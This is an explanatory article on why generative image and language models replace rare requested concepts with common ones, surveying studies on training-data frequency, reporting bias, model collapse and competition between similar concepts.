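# How dominant concepts crowd out rare ones in generative models

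## What it means for a common concept to replace a rare one

Generative models produce images, text or sound from a written prompt. They learn from very large collections of examples in which a few things appear often and most appear rarely, and their output favours the common ones. Sometimes a model produces the common concept even when the prompt asks for a rare one. Qwen-Image, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, draws a man for the prompt "a mover helping with relocation". Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, changed the prompt to "a woman mover helping with relocation", and the model still drew a man in every image they sampled. The same happens with objects. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) includes the examples "A yawning orange" and "A shrimp made of steel", for which the images drift towards an ordinary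 orange and an ordinary shrimp.

A *concept* is anything a prompt can name and an output can show or state: an object, an attribute, a relation, a person, a place or a fact. "Woman mover" and "a clock at 2:35" are both concepts. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an output contains what the prompt specifies.

### From prompt to output

Researchers describe a generative model of this kind as a conditional probability distribution, p(x | c). Here c is the prompt, x is a possible output, and p(x | c) is the probability that the model produces x when it receives c. One prompt has many possible outputs and the user sees a single draw from them; another random starting number, or seed, gives another draw. Now suppose the prompt leaves some feature open, such as the mover's sex, and write a for the value that feature takes. Then

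p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | a, c)

so the probability of any picture depends partly on how the model spreads its bets over the open feature. If nearly all the movers in the training photographs are men, a model that has learned its data well puts nearly all of p(a | c) on "man". Once the prompt contains the word "woman", that term ought to swing over to "woman", however few such photographs there were. In the Qwen-Image example it did not swing far enough.

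Most image generators work by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over some tens of steps. A separate network, the text encoder, turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) explains how those numbers steer the picture in Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that much of the research uses. At every step, cross-attention computes a set of weights over the prompt's tokens for each patch of the emerging image. The weights sum to one, and a token with a high weight passes more information into that patch. Nothing guarantees that every word gets a high weight in some patch, and a noun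 that no patch attends to does not appear in the picture.

Classifier-free guidance also strengthens the text's influence on the output. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε_∅), and the sampler uses λε_c + (1 − λ)ε_∅. When λ is above 1, this amplifies the difference the prompt makes, but it adds little to the effect of a word that barely changes the prediction.

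Newer image models have changed much of this design. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 as putting text tokens and image patches into one sequence, so that information flows in both directions. These models also use flow matching, in which the network learns the direction of a straight path between noise and image. According to *Not all tokens contribute equally to diffusion learning* (2026), the encoder may be CLIP (a network that learned to match pictures with captions), T5 (a text model) or a full vision-language model. In all of these designs, attention still connects the words to the picture.

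A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives an example in which a model completing "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 3% to "students". A sampler then draws one token from these probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. At τ = 0.5, "participants" goes from less than three times as likely as "students" to about seven times as likely. At low temperature, the model therefore produces common continuations more often than they occur in the data.

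Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, using the same next-token objective. They then usually collect people's rankings of alternative answers, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those rankings, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, the result of that check can serve as the reward. Each of these steps moves probability from some answers to others, so a lopsided distribution in a finished assistant may come from the data, post-training or the sampler's settings.

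### The long tail, defaults and overrides

*Concept frequency* is the number of training examples in which a concept appears. Researchers count appearances in the text, in the images or in both together, and the choice can matter because many photographs show things that no caption mentions. In a large dataset, a few concepts appear very often, while many others, called the *long tail*, each appear rarely.

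A list of rare words would miss many rare concepts, because common things can combine in rare ways. *RADIANCE* (2026) defines a rare concept as one whose probability in the training data is near zero, and distinguishes rare parts from rare combinations. Dolphins and thorns are both common, but almost nobody has photographed a dolphin with thorns. Ten thousand concepts make about fifty million pairs, and no dataset covers more than a small fraction of them well. Much of what people ask image generators for is rare combinations, because they can easily find photographs of ordinary things elsewhere.

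A *default* is what a model produces when the prompt leaves a feature open. An *override* is the failure in which the default appears even though the prompt asked for something else. For example, watch advertisements conventionally set the hands at ten past ten, and image generators do the same. A clock at 10:10 is a default if the prompt named no time and an override if the prompt named 2:35, as in Cazzaniga's tests in *It's Always 10:10* (2026). The two pictures may be identical, so distinguishing a default from an override requires knowing the prompt.

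The distinction between a default and an override matters because a default breaks no instruction. If a prompt for a clock doesn't specify a time, the model still has to put the hands somewhere. People may still object to a default, often with good reason. For example, all four models that Dai and colleagues tried drew a white couple when prompted for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom. But that objection is about what the model should assume, and the user can in principle remove the assumption by adding one word to the prompt. This doesn't work for an override, where the prompt already includes the detail and the model draws something else. An override can also be measured against a right answer, because the prompt specifies one.

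A model can have a strong default and still follow requests that go against it, so defaults and overrides need separate measurement. Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each scene, one that left an attribute open, one that asked for the stereotypical attribute and one that asked for its opposite. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's pictures for the open prompt showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded in 97% of images, while equally explicit requests for the opposite succeeded in 54%. The stereotype appeared instead in 31% of the images for those contrary requests, which is the override rate, and the remaining 15% or so showed neither attribute. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenes whose open prompt leaned towards a stereotype (1,831 of 4,705 candidates).

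How can a default survive an explicit instruction? Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture:

p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) · p(x)

The factor p(c | x) expresses how well the prompt fits a given image, and p(x) is how probable such an image is before any prompt is given. In a hypothetical example, if pictures of male movers are 50 times as probable beforehand as pictures of female movers, and the words "a woman mover" fit a picture of a woman 20 times better than a picture of a man, the odds still favour a man by 5 to 2. If the model treated the words as fitting 1,000 times better, the odds would favour a woman by 20 to 1. On this account, the word "woman" has an effect even when the model produces a man, but the effect is too small to outweigh the difference in prior probability. A real diffusion network does not compute these two factors separately, and guidance changes the balance between them, so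 this calculation is only an illustration.

"Default" has a second use in the literature. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) uses "default images" for the similar pictures that the generator Midjourney returns for many unrelated prompts it cannot interpret. The Tagalog word "pagpag", which names a dish made from scavenged leftovers, may produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. That picture is a stock response to an unknown word rather than a more common version of the dish, so it is not a default in the sense used for clocks and movers.

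### Substitution, omission and blending

In *substitution*, one form of this failure, the image shows something other than what was requested. For the prompt "a tea cup of iced coke", a recurring example in *Lost in Translation* (2024), models draw a transparent glass of cola instead of a tea cup because they associate iced cola with glasses. In another form, models draw a general category instead of a specific one. *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025) reports that image models illustrating the entries of a taxonomy tend to fail near its most specific levels, where they draw the parent category without the features that distinguish the child.

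A model may also substitute the common object when a prompt asks for something to be missing, because the ordinary object comes with the part that the prompt excludes. In an example from *UReason* (2026), the prompt specified a cup "empty except for the ice", but the model put brown liquid in it. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) reports that when ChatGPT was asked in November 2024 for a violin with strings but no bridge, it included a bridge in all three attempts. In July 2025 the same request succeeded, as did one for a rabbit with four ears that had also failed three times. Of the 11 prompts that ChatGPT had failed in November, it still failed only four. These trials were few and informal, but they show that no particular override can be assumed to be permanent.

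*Omission* means that one of several requested things is missing. Given "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", Stable Diffusion drew the bowl and no cat, a failure that Chefer and colleagues named "catastrophic neglect". Given "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", an example from Jeong and Lee's *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025), it usually drew the castle without the coaster. Newer architectures still omit objects. Baek and colleagues report that FLUX.1's success rate fell from 81% on prompts with two objects to 18% on prompts with six, and Stable Diffusion 3.5's fell from 82% to 24%. If each object had a fixed, independent chance of going missing, the two-object rates would imply success on a little over half of the six-object prompts. The actual rates are far lower, which suggests that the objects interfere with one another. Omission doesn't require rare objects, since the test prompts include common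 ones, as in "a photo of a car and a book".

In *blending*, the features of several concepts mix. *TILT* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for restoring neglected concepts and shows cases where it still fails. In the image for "a photo of a horse and a giraffe", the largest animal had a horse's body and a giraffe's coat. In the image for "a brown banana and a green bear", the colours were swapped.

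The image with the swapped colours shows a green banana and a brown bear, both more ordinary than what the prompt described. It can be classified as blending, because the colours attached to the wrong nouns, or as two overrides at once. Another image from the same collection can also be classified in more than one way. The prompt asked for a green bus and a purple microwave, but the output shows two buses, one green and one purple, so the microwave is missing and a second bus has taken its place. The three labels describe what is visible in an output, not what caused it.

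### Crowding out and its neighbours

A rare concept can fail because the model learned it badly or because a stronger concept took its place. *Crowding out* refers to the second case, and the *dominant concept* is the one that appears at the other's expense, whether or not it is more frequent. The images that Dai and colleagues collected show both kinds of failure. Where Qwen-Image had no stereotyped default, requests for either attribute succeeded only about 38% of the time, but the stereotyped attribute appeared in just 2.8% of requests for the contrary one. Most failures showed neither attribute, so the requested attribute was hard to draw or recognise but was not being crowded out. Where the defaults were strongest, the stereotyped attribute appeared in place of the requested one eleven times as often.

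One way to check whether a model has learned a rare concept is to request it alone. *RADIANCE* reports that unusual attributes disappear even when the model can produce each component in isolation, which suggests that the concepts compete rather than that the model never learned them. The evidence about where in the model the loss occurs is less decisive. *Follow the Flow* (2025) examined the text encoder separately from the rest of an image model and found that it had represented the concept correctly for most of the missing items. In those cases the failure came later, during image generation, which could still mean that the diffusion network had never learned what the concept looks like.

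Memorisation also makes a model repeat its training data, but in a narrower sense. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes a picture as memorised when its training caption makes the model generate a near-identical copy across different seeds. Jeong and Lee note that the main cause is heavy duplication of particular image-caption pairs. A common concept can crowd out a rare one without the model copying any picture. For example, a generated watch may have a case, strap and dial that appear in no photograph, and repeat only the position of the hands at 10:10.

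Crowding out overlaps with factual error, but either can occur without the other. Language models produce hallucinations, which are plausible but fabricated statements. Barolo gives invented references as an example. An invented reference need not have replaced anything. If a user asked who wrote an obscure novel and the model named a famous author of similar books, that would be crowding out, because a specific, better-known answer would have replaced the right one. Many overrides, however, involve no factual error. If a user asks for an imaginary mover who is a woman and the model produces a man, the output doesn't match the request, but it gets no fact wrong because the mover doesn't exist.

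The last related concept is *model collapse*, the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models. (It differs from *mode collapse*, in which a single model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many are valid.) *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a loop in which a model trains on real data, its samples train a second model, that model's samples train a third, and so on. Rare items are lost first, because any finite sample may miss them, and the next model cannot learn them from samples that don't include them. Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses according to which the severe results depend on strong assumptions, and several studies reviewed in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*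 (2026) found that keeping the earlier real and synthetic data in the training pool prevents complete collapse. Crowding out can happen without this loop, since a model trained once, entirely on photographs that people took, can draw a clock face showing 10:10 when asked for 2:35. But the loop could make it worse. If a model draws a male mover for a user who asked for a female one, and the image ends up on the web, the next model may learn from it.

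## How often a concept appears in the training data and what that predicts

When a generator draws an ordinary orange instead of a yawning one, the simplest explanation is that its training data contained many ordinary oranges and few or no yawning ones. Testing this kind of explanation requires measuring, for many concepts, how often each appears in the training data and how well the model handles it.

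### Counting appearances

Image models learn from pairs, each made up of an image and its caption. A concept can appear in either half of a pair, so Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted it in three ways:

- The caption count is the number of pairs whose caption names the concept.
- The image count is the number of pairs whose image shows it.
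- The matched count is the number of pairs in which the caption names it and the image shows it.

To count captions, they reduced each one to its nouns in dictionary form, so that "dogs" counts as "dog", and looked up which captions contained each concept's name. If the name had several words, they counted the captions that contained all of them. To count images, they used a tagging model called RAM++, which estimates the probability that an image shows each item on a list. They accepted only tags with a probability of at least 0.7, because lower thresholds let in too many wrong tags. Their main results use the matched count.

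The three counts differ partly because captions leave out some things in the picture and mention others that aren't in it, such as an accessory that a shop lists but doesn't show. Some of the difference is counting error. The word "crane" names both a bird and a machine, and Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, had to exclude captions containing certain other words to separate them. Udandarao and colleagues also counted the pairs whose caption and image had no listed concept in common. These made up 5% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and 36% of YFCC-15M, a collection of photographs from Flickr. A pair with even one shared concept is left out of this count, so mismatches between caption and image on particular concepts are more common than the percentages suggest.

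The counts confirmed that the data have a long tail, with more than two thirds of the concepts appearing at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. Largely the same concepts were rare in each dataset, and the correlations between the datasets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Replacing one web collection with another will therefore leave many of the same gaps.

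### The log-linear relation

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests and compared their frequencies in five training datasets with the performance of 34 models. Ten of the models were CLIP models, which match pictures with text, and 24 were image generators. A CLIP model can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of class names and choosing the best match. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model was not trained on the test's labelled examples. Udandarao and colleagues dispute the term in their title because the models did well mainly on concepts that appeared many times in the pretraining data.

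On average, performance rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of frequency:

score = a + b · log₁₀ f

Here f is the concept's frequency, b is the number of points gained each time f grows tenfold, and a sets the height of the line. The values of a and b depend on the model and the test. Suppose that b is 10 and that a concept with 100 examples scores 30%:

| Examples of the concept | Score | Extra examples needed for the last 10 points |
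|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

Each further gain of 10 points requires ten times as much data as the one before. This is the exponential need for data described in the study. The line has to flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.

Under this formula, making the whole dataset ten times larger without changing its composition raises every concept's score by b points, so the gap between a common concept and a rare one stays the same. Adding pictures of only the rare concept narrows the gap. In the example above, 1,000 extra pictures would raise the score of a concept that had 100 by about 10 points, but would add less than a hundredth of a point for a concept that already had a million.

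Common concepts may score higher because, with more training pictures, they are more likely to have some that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a version of LAION with 200 million image-caption pairs and used a copy without the 50 million pairs most similar to test images. Scores fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. It also held for a model whose 30 million training images and captions were all synthetic, with a different distribution of concepts, and when they measured frequency by captions alone or images alone. These checks make close copies of the test images an unlikely explanation. Some other difference between common and rare concepts could still explain the relation, because none of the comparisons changed only a concept's frequency.

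To test rare concepts, the same researchers built *Let It Wag!*, a set of about 130,000 images of 290 concepts that were among the rarest in all the datasets, such as the A310 aircraft, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. These concepts appear about 1,100 times each on average in LAION-400M, according to *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). All 40 CLIP-type models did worse on this set than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. One medium-sized model trained on LAION-400M scored 67% on ImageNet and 39% on *Let It Wag!*. The best model on the rare concepts, a much larger one trained on more carefully filtered data, scored 83% and 72%, so the gap can shrink considerably. Some of the gap may not be due to frequency, because many of the rare concepts are species or aircraft variants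 that closely resemble related ones and would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

### Weaker evidence for image generators

Generated pictures can't be marked right or wrong as simply as a classifier's answers, so Udandarao and colleagues used two automatic scores for the 24 generators. The alignment score uses a CLIP model to estimate how well a picture fits the prompt, and the aesthetic score estimates how attractive people would find it. Their main plots for generators show the aesthetic score, which is a poor guide to faithfulness because an attractive picture of the wrong bird can score well. The alignment score measures faithfulness more directly, but CLIP itself handles rare concepts badly, so it may give a low score to a correct picture of one.

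The trend was also weaker for generators than for classifiers, which the researchers attributed to the fact that most concepts in the test prompts were common in the training data. Existing human ratings did not show the trend consistently, so the researchers ran a small study in which Stable Diffusion drew portraits of 360 public figures and six people compared them with real photographs. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often the person's name appeared in captions. Portraits of named people are a special case, however, because a model has to learn each face almost individually.

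They also compared the 25 rarest concepts in *Let It Wag!* with 25 of the most frequent concepts. For each generated image, a separate vision model searched a gallery of real photographs for the closest match. The match showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare concepts, depending on the generator. This test measures whether the requested concept appears, but covers only 50 concepts and three generators.

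*Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) examined triads of subject, verb and object, such as "dog chasing a ball", instead of single objects. It compared people's ratings of the generated pictures with estimates of how often each triad occurred in LAION captions. The model tended to do better on common triads, although it succeeded on some that appeared ten times or fewer in the training data. A word's role in the triad also mattered, so a count of the word alone would not have predicted some failures. Balls are common in captions, but usually as the thing somebody chases or throws, and when the prompt was "ball chasing a dog", the model drew two dogs.

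### Averages, exceptions and interventions

The straight lines in these studies describe averages. Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts by frequency and plotted each group's mean score, which hides most of the variation between concepts. Suppose the accuracies of classes with the same frequency typically differ from their mean by 25 points. The mean of 40 such classes will typically be off by only about 4 points, because random variation in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of items. A plot of means can therefore look almost perfectly straight even when frequency is a poor predictor of any particular class's accuracy.

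Wen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often individual ImageNet classes appeared in the training data and how accurately large CLIP models recognised them. Accuracy was lower on average for rare classes, but it varied widely. In YFCC-15M, they found 29 classes with fewer than ten appearances each, yet a CLIP model trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them. The model recognised every test picture of one class that they had counted three times, and none of another that they had counted once. Their word search may have missed some appearances, so the true counts could be higher.

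Part of the reason is how CLIP learns. At each training step, it picks the right caption for a picture from those in the current batch. Many common classes are missing from each batch, so a rare class doesn't compete with all of them at every step. Wen and colleagues tested this by training ordinary image classifiers with a random subset of the classes at each step, which reduced their bias towards frequent classes. The effect of frequency therefore depends on the training method as well as the data. Generative models don't train by choosing among captions, and Wen and colleagues suspect that these models are more vulnerable to rare data than CLIP is.

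Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) extended the result to combinations of objects in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP models on photographs containing objects that had each appeared in the training data, but never all together. The models matched captions to the right photographs nearly as often as for familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted the models' success. For two objects this is √(f₁ · f₂), so a tenfold increase in either frequency helps equally. If one object has 100 examples and the other a million, that increase takes 900 more pictures of the first or nine million more of the second, so in practice the rare object limits performance.

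This is encouraging for people who want unusual combinations, but the test photographs were real and showed plausible scenes. Finding a photograph of two objects also requires less than drawing them in an unusual relation. For a combination such as a dolphin with thorns, researchers need to separate the rarity of the pair from the rarity of its parts. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) does so with pointwise mutual information:

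PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [ p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) · p(c₂)) ]

The numerator of the PMI ratio is the share of captions that contain both words, and the denominator is the share expected if the words occurred independently. If "dolphin" occurred in one caption in 10,000 and "thorn" in one in 100,000, they would appear together by chance in one caption in a billion, or less than one in all of LAION-400M. A negative PMI means that two words appear together less often than chance would predict.

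The best evidence that frequency itself has an effect comes from changing it. Liang and colleagues grouped training images into clusters of similar pictures, then drew fewer samples from large clusters and more from small ones. They made each cluster's share proportional to its original size raised to the power 0.2, so a cluster 1,000 times as large as another contributes only about four times as many samples. The rebalanced model scored 42.1% on *Let It Wag!*, compared with 31.9% for a model trained on the same number of randomly drawn samples from LAION-400M. Its ImageNet score was also higher, at 65.0% compared with 59.8%.

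The rebalanced model also trained on a fresh selection of images in each pass through the data, which could explain some of the gain. On another dataset, where both models got fresh selections, rebalancing still raised the *Let It Wag!* score from 36.2% to 46.5%. Much of the extra exposure came from repeating the same few images, so repetition alone seems to help. In the same study, a finer plot of accuracy against frequency, with 25 bins of 40 classes, again showed a roughly log-linear trend, but the researchers could not explain why some frequent classes did poorly.

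Developers of image generators now rebalance their data as well. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes web data as dominated by generic portraits and common objects, and adds a rebalancing stage when preparing about 300 million image-text pairs. *WeLM-Image* (2026) sets a quota of images for each concept in a large vocabulary instead of sampling according to web frequency. For models like these, a concept's count in the raw web data no longer shows how often it appeared in training. Quotas can't make up for missing images, though, and the WeLM-Image pipeline keeps a list of the concepts for which it found too few.

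*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) found a related pattern in how language models encode facts such as the capital of France. In some cases, a single linear operation converts a model's internal representation of a country into that of its capital. This was much more likely for relations whose subjects and objects, such as France and Paris, often appeared together in the pretraining text. The link was strong enough to estimate, from a model's internal representations, how often terms appeared in its training data.

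### What captions leave out

All these counts treat each appearance as equally useful, but a caption that names something missing from its picture may teach a model the wrong lesson. *The Association Between Training Data and Text-to-Image Generation Capabilities* proposes a measure called the training appearance ratio, which compares the number of training images that depict certain entities with the number of captions that mention them:

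appearance ratio = images depicting the entities / captions mentioning them

Suppose that 10,000 captions mention saddles but 2,000 images show one, while 1,000 captions mention kettles and 900 images show one. Saddles are more frequent by either count, but their ratio of images to captions is 0.2, compared with 0.9 for kettles. The study aimed to explain why models often omit an entity even when a prompt names only two or three. It found that this ratio correlated with successful generation more strongly than existing frequency measures did. A possible reason is that a model can fit its training data well while ignoring a word if the images often lack what the word names, but the correlation does not establish this mechanism.

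People also systematically leave things out of captions, which linguists call reporting bias. They usually give only as much information as their audience needs, so they rarely mention that a cat is to the left of a dog, how many people are in a crowd or what is absent from a photograph. They also tend to omit obvious properties. "Green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana" because people tend to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. Counting captions can therefore make unusual cases look more common than typical ones.

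In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched a version of LAION with about two billion captions for language about space, time, number and negation. They checked samples by hand to exclude false matches such as "right of way". They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions described a spatial relation visible in the picture, and 0.1% contained a relevant negation. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2% of captions.

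About two million captions make up 0.1% of two billion, far more than the thousand or so in which a typical *Let It Wag!* concept appears in LAION-400M. Yet a large CLIP model trained on the two-billion version identified 59% of the rare objects from 290 names, while a model of the same design chose the right spatial relation from four options only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. So counts that predict success with objects don't predict it with relations. Kamath and colleagues suggest that visual consistency explains the difference. For example, black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes with little in common.

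More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Across 32 CLIP models trained on 80 million to two billion image-text pairs, larger scale did not improve performance on spatial or temporal questions and barely improved it on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either. A larger collection of captions contains more of what people choose to mention, but it still lacks what they usually leave out.

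Asking people for the missing information worked better. Annotators given a standard captioning instruction used a relevant negation in 2 of 100 captions, compared with 52 of 100 when the instruction explicitly asked for negation, among other things. Training a large model on such captions was too expensive, so the researchers fine-tuned an existing one on data in which 39% of examples involved counting. It scored 54.4% on a counting test, compared with 50.7% when fine-tuned on an equal amount of data with few counting examples. These tests all concern models that interpret images. Generators also learn from captions, so the same omissions could affect them, but these experiments did not test that.

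### Training on generated images

As generated pictures spread across the web, they change the frequencies that later models learn from. Rare concepts can disappear from a model's output even if the model reproduces every concept's share perfectly. If a concept accounts for one picture in a million, a sample of a million pictures has a 37% chance of containing none. If a user posts an override with the original prompt as its caption, the rare concept's appearance ratio also falls.

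Keeping the earlier data limits this loss, but Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that biased selection can undo the protection. They analysed a simple model in which the data follow a bell curve and each generation learns from samples generated by the previous one. With 100 samples per generation, about 98% of the variety survives on average if the old data stay in the pool. But if each generation keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, variety shrinks towards zero even when the old data remain. Their main concern is institutions such as hospitals, which check synthetic data against their own limited records, but the mathematics also covers choosing outputs by preference. People who generate several pictures and post the most conventional one could have a similar effect.

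### The argument from frequency

Put together, the evidence supports an argument with three premises:

1. In data from the web, a few concepts appear very often and most appear rarely.
2. On average, models handle a concept better the more often it appears, and each equal gain takes a multiple of the examples needed for the one before.
3. The additional examples cause at least part of the improvement.

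It follows that models will, on average, handle rare concepts worse than common ones. The long tail of rare concepts is well documented in web data, although developers who rebalance their training sets make it less severe. The relation between frequency and performance is well established for CLIP's object recognition but less well established for image generators, and it does not hold for spatial relations. Liang and colleagues' experiment supports the premise that frequency affects performance, but only for recognition.

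Even if all three premises held for every generator, they would imply only that rare concepts fail more often, not what appears instead. The formula includes the requested concept's frequency but nothing about the alternatives, so it assigns the same score to two equally rare concepts even if one has a famous lookalike and the other has none. A failed picture of a wormsnake could show a more familiar snake, a worm or an unrecognisable tangle, and all three would count as the same failure. Udandarao and colleagues observed different kinds of error among their rare concepts. When asked for a chuck-will's-widow, a North American bird, a generator drew the wrong concept, whereas its attempt at an ocarina, a small wind instrument, showed no sign that it had learned what the word means.

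*Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* includes examples that are even harder to explain by frequency alone. In failed pictures of very rare triads, the subject or the object was usually missing. In failed pictures of frequent triads, the subject was present and usually the object too, but the relation between them often appeared to be a more common one than the prompt had specified. These are only a handful of examples, but in them the model substituted something more common when training examples were plentiful. Predicting such substitutions requires knowing which other concepts resemble the requested one and how strongly the model is biased towards them. Wen and colleagues found some evidence of this in image recognition, where the classes on which large CLIP models failed were well separated from most others and were confused mainly with a few close neighbours.

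## How a frequent concept competes with a rare one that resembles it

The okapi is a forest relative of the giraffe with striped hindquarters, and it appears in far fewer photographs than the zebra. If an image model draws a zebra when asked for an okapi, its training data may have included too few okapi photographs for it to learn what the animal looks like. Or the zebra photographs may have interfered, and the same okapi photographs would have been enough in a dataset with fewer zebras. Only the second explanation involves competition, which is necessary for crowding out. The log-linear relation can't distinguish the two explanations because it doesn't account for the number of zebra photographs. A proper test would vary that number while keeping the okapi photographs the same.

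### Why an ideal model would keep them apart

A generative model's distribution p(x | c) adds up to one for each prompt separately. In idealised form, training on captioned pictures minimises

loss = − Σ_c Σₓ n(x, c) · log p(x | c)

where n(x, c) is the number of times picture x occurs with caption c. If the model can choose p(x | c) freely for every caption, the best choice is n(x, c) / n(c), the picture's share of all the pictures with that caption. Suppose that 60 of 100 okapi photographs show a forest and 40 show a zoo. The ideal model then draws a forest 60% of the time, whether the dataset has a hundred zebras or a hundred million. It may draw okapis badly, since 100 photographs cover few poses and angles, but it has no reason to draw a zebra.

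Bayes' rule gives the same answer, even though it includes the prior probability p(x), which is high for zebra pictures. If nobody captions a zebra as an okapi, p("okapi" | zebra picture) is zero, so p(zebra picture | "okapi") is also zero, however large the prior.

Real models depart from this ideal in several ways. They use the same parameters for all prompts, so an adjustment that improves zebras can also change what the model draws for "okapi", especially if it represents the two words or the two animals similarly. If people caption some zebra photographs "okapi", even an ideal model will reproduce the mistake. Capacity is also limited. By the formula above, a network that can't store every distinction does best to store those that reduce the loss most. With a thousand zebra pictures for every okapi picture, a small improvement per zebra picture reduces the loss a thousand times as much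 as the same improvement per okapi picture.

### A calculation with okapis and zebras

Suppose a dataset contains 100 okapi images and 100,000 zebra images. The model represents each image as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the prompt "okapi" makes it sample from one region of that space. Suppose all the okapi images fall in that region, along with 1% of the zebra images. The region then holds 100 okapis and 1,000 zebras, so okapis make up 9% of its images. If only 0.01% of the zebra images fall there, the region holds 10 zebras, and okapis make up 91%.

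In general,

okapi share = r / (r + εf)

where r is the number of okapi images, f is the number of zebra images and ε is the fraction of zebra images that stray into the okapi region. The two animals are equally common there when ε equals r / f, which is 0.1% in this example.

Better separation can therefore outweigh a large difference in frequency. Reducing the stray rate from 1% to 0.01% raised the okapi share from 9% to 91% with no new photographs. At a stray rate of 1%, reaching the same share would take 9,900 more okapi photographs. Making the whole dataset ten times larger would not change the share by itself, because r and f would grow by the same factor.

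The formula also shows why the most frequent concept isn't necessarily the dominant one. A dataset may have ten million pictures of cars, but if none of them fall in the okapi region, they don't affect okapis. The stray rates are invented, and a real network has no sharp border around a concept. The calculation therefore only shows how frequency and resemblance trade off.

### Reversed scenes in image generation

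An astronaut riding a horse is an obvious competitor to a horse riding an astronaut, because both scenes involve the same two participants and the same verb. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, by Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick, found that common scenes are easier to draw than rare ones, and also tested whether the frequency of one scene affects how well a model draws its reverse. Lovering and Pavlick chose Stable Diffusion 2.1 because its training captions are public, and used a parser to extract the subjects, verbs and objects from those captions. They generated one picture for each of about 769 prompts. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

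A regression estimated the effect of each count while holding the others constant. When the reverse scene never appeared in the captions, each tenfold increase in the requested scene's count raised the rating by 0.31. This concerns the requested scene's own frequency. Evidence of competition would have to come from the reverse scene's count, whose effect depended on which order the prompt used:

| Requested scene | Change in rating for each tenfold increase in the reverse scene | p-value |
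|---|---|---|
| Never seen, though its reverse was | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Seen, but less often than its reverse | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Seen more often than its reverse | −0.40 | below 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the reverse scene's count made no difference. Lovering and Pavlick state in their abstract that a frequent relation makes its reverse harder to draw, but the effect is clear only in the last row, where the requested scene was more common than its reverse. For prompts like "horse riding astronaut", where competition should matter most, the effect was small and could be due to chance. They acknowledge that they found no strong evidence that this prompt fails because its reverse is common.

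The large effect in the last row may also have a cause other than competition. Scenes that occur in both orders often involve two people or animals, either of which could act on the other, and such scenes may be harder to draw or judge. The small effects in the other rows, however, may understate competition, because ratings for unseen scenes were already low (a median of 0.25, compared with 0.75 for scenes seen in only the requested order) and had less room to fall.

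A word's usual role had a clearer effect on the unseen scenes. The rating fell by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in how often the subject appeared elsewhere as an object. This suggests that "ball chasing a dog" competes mainly with the ball's usual role as an object, rather than with the specific scene of a dog chasing a ball.

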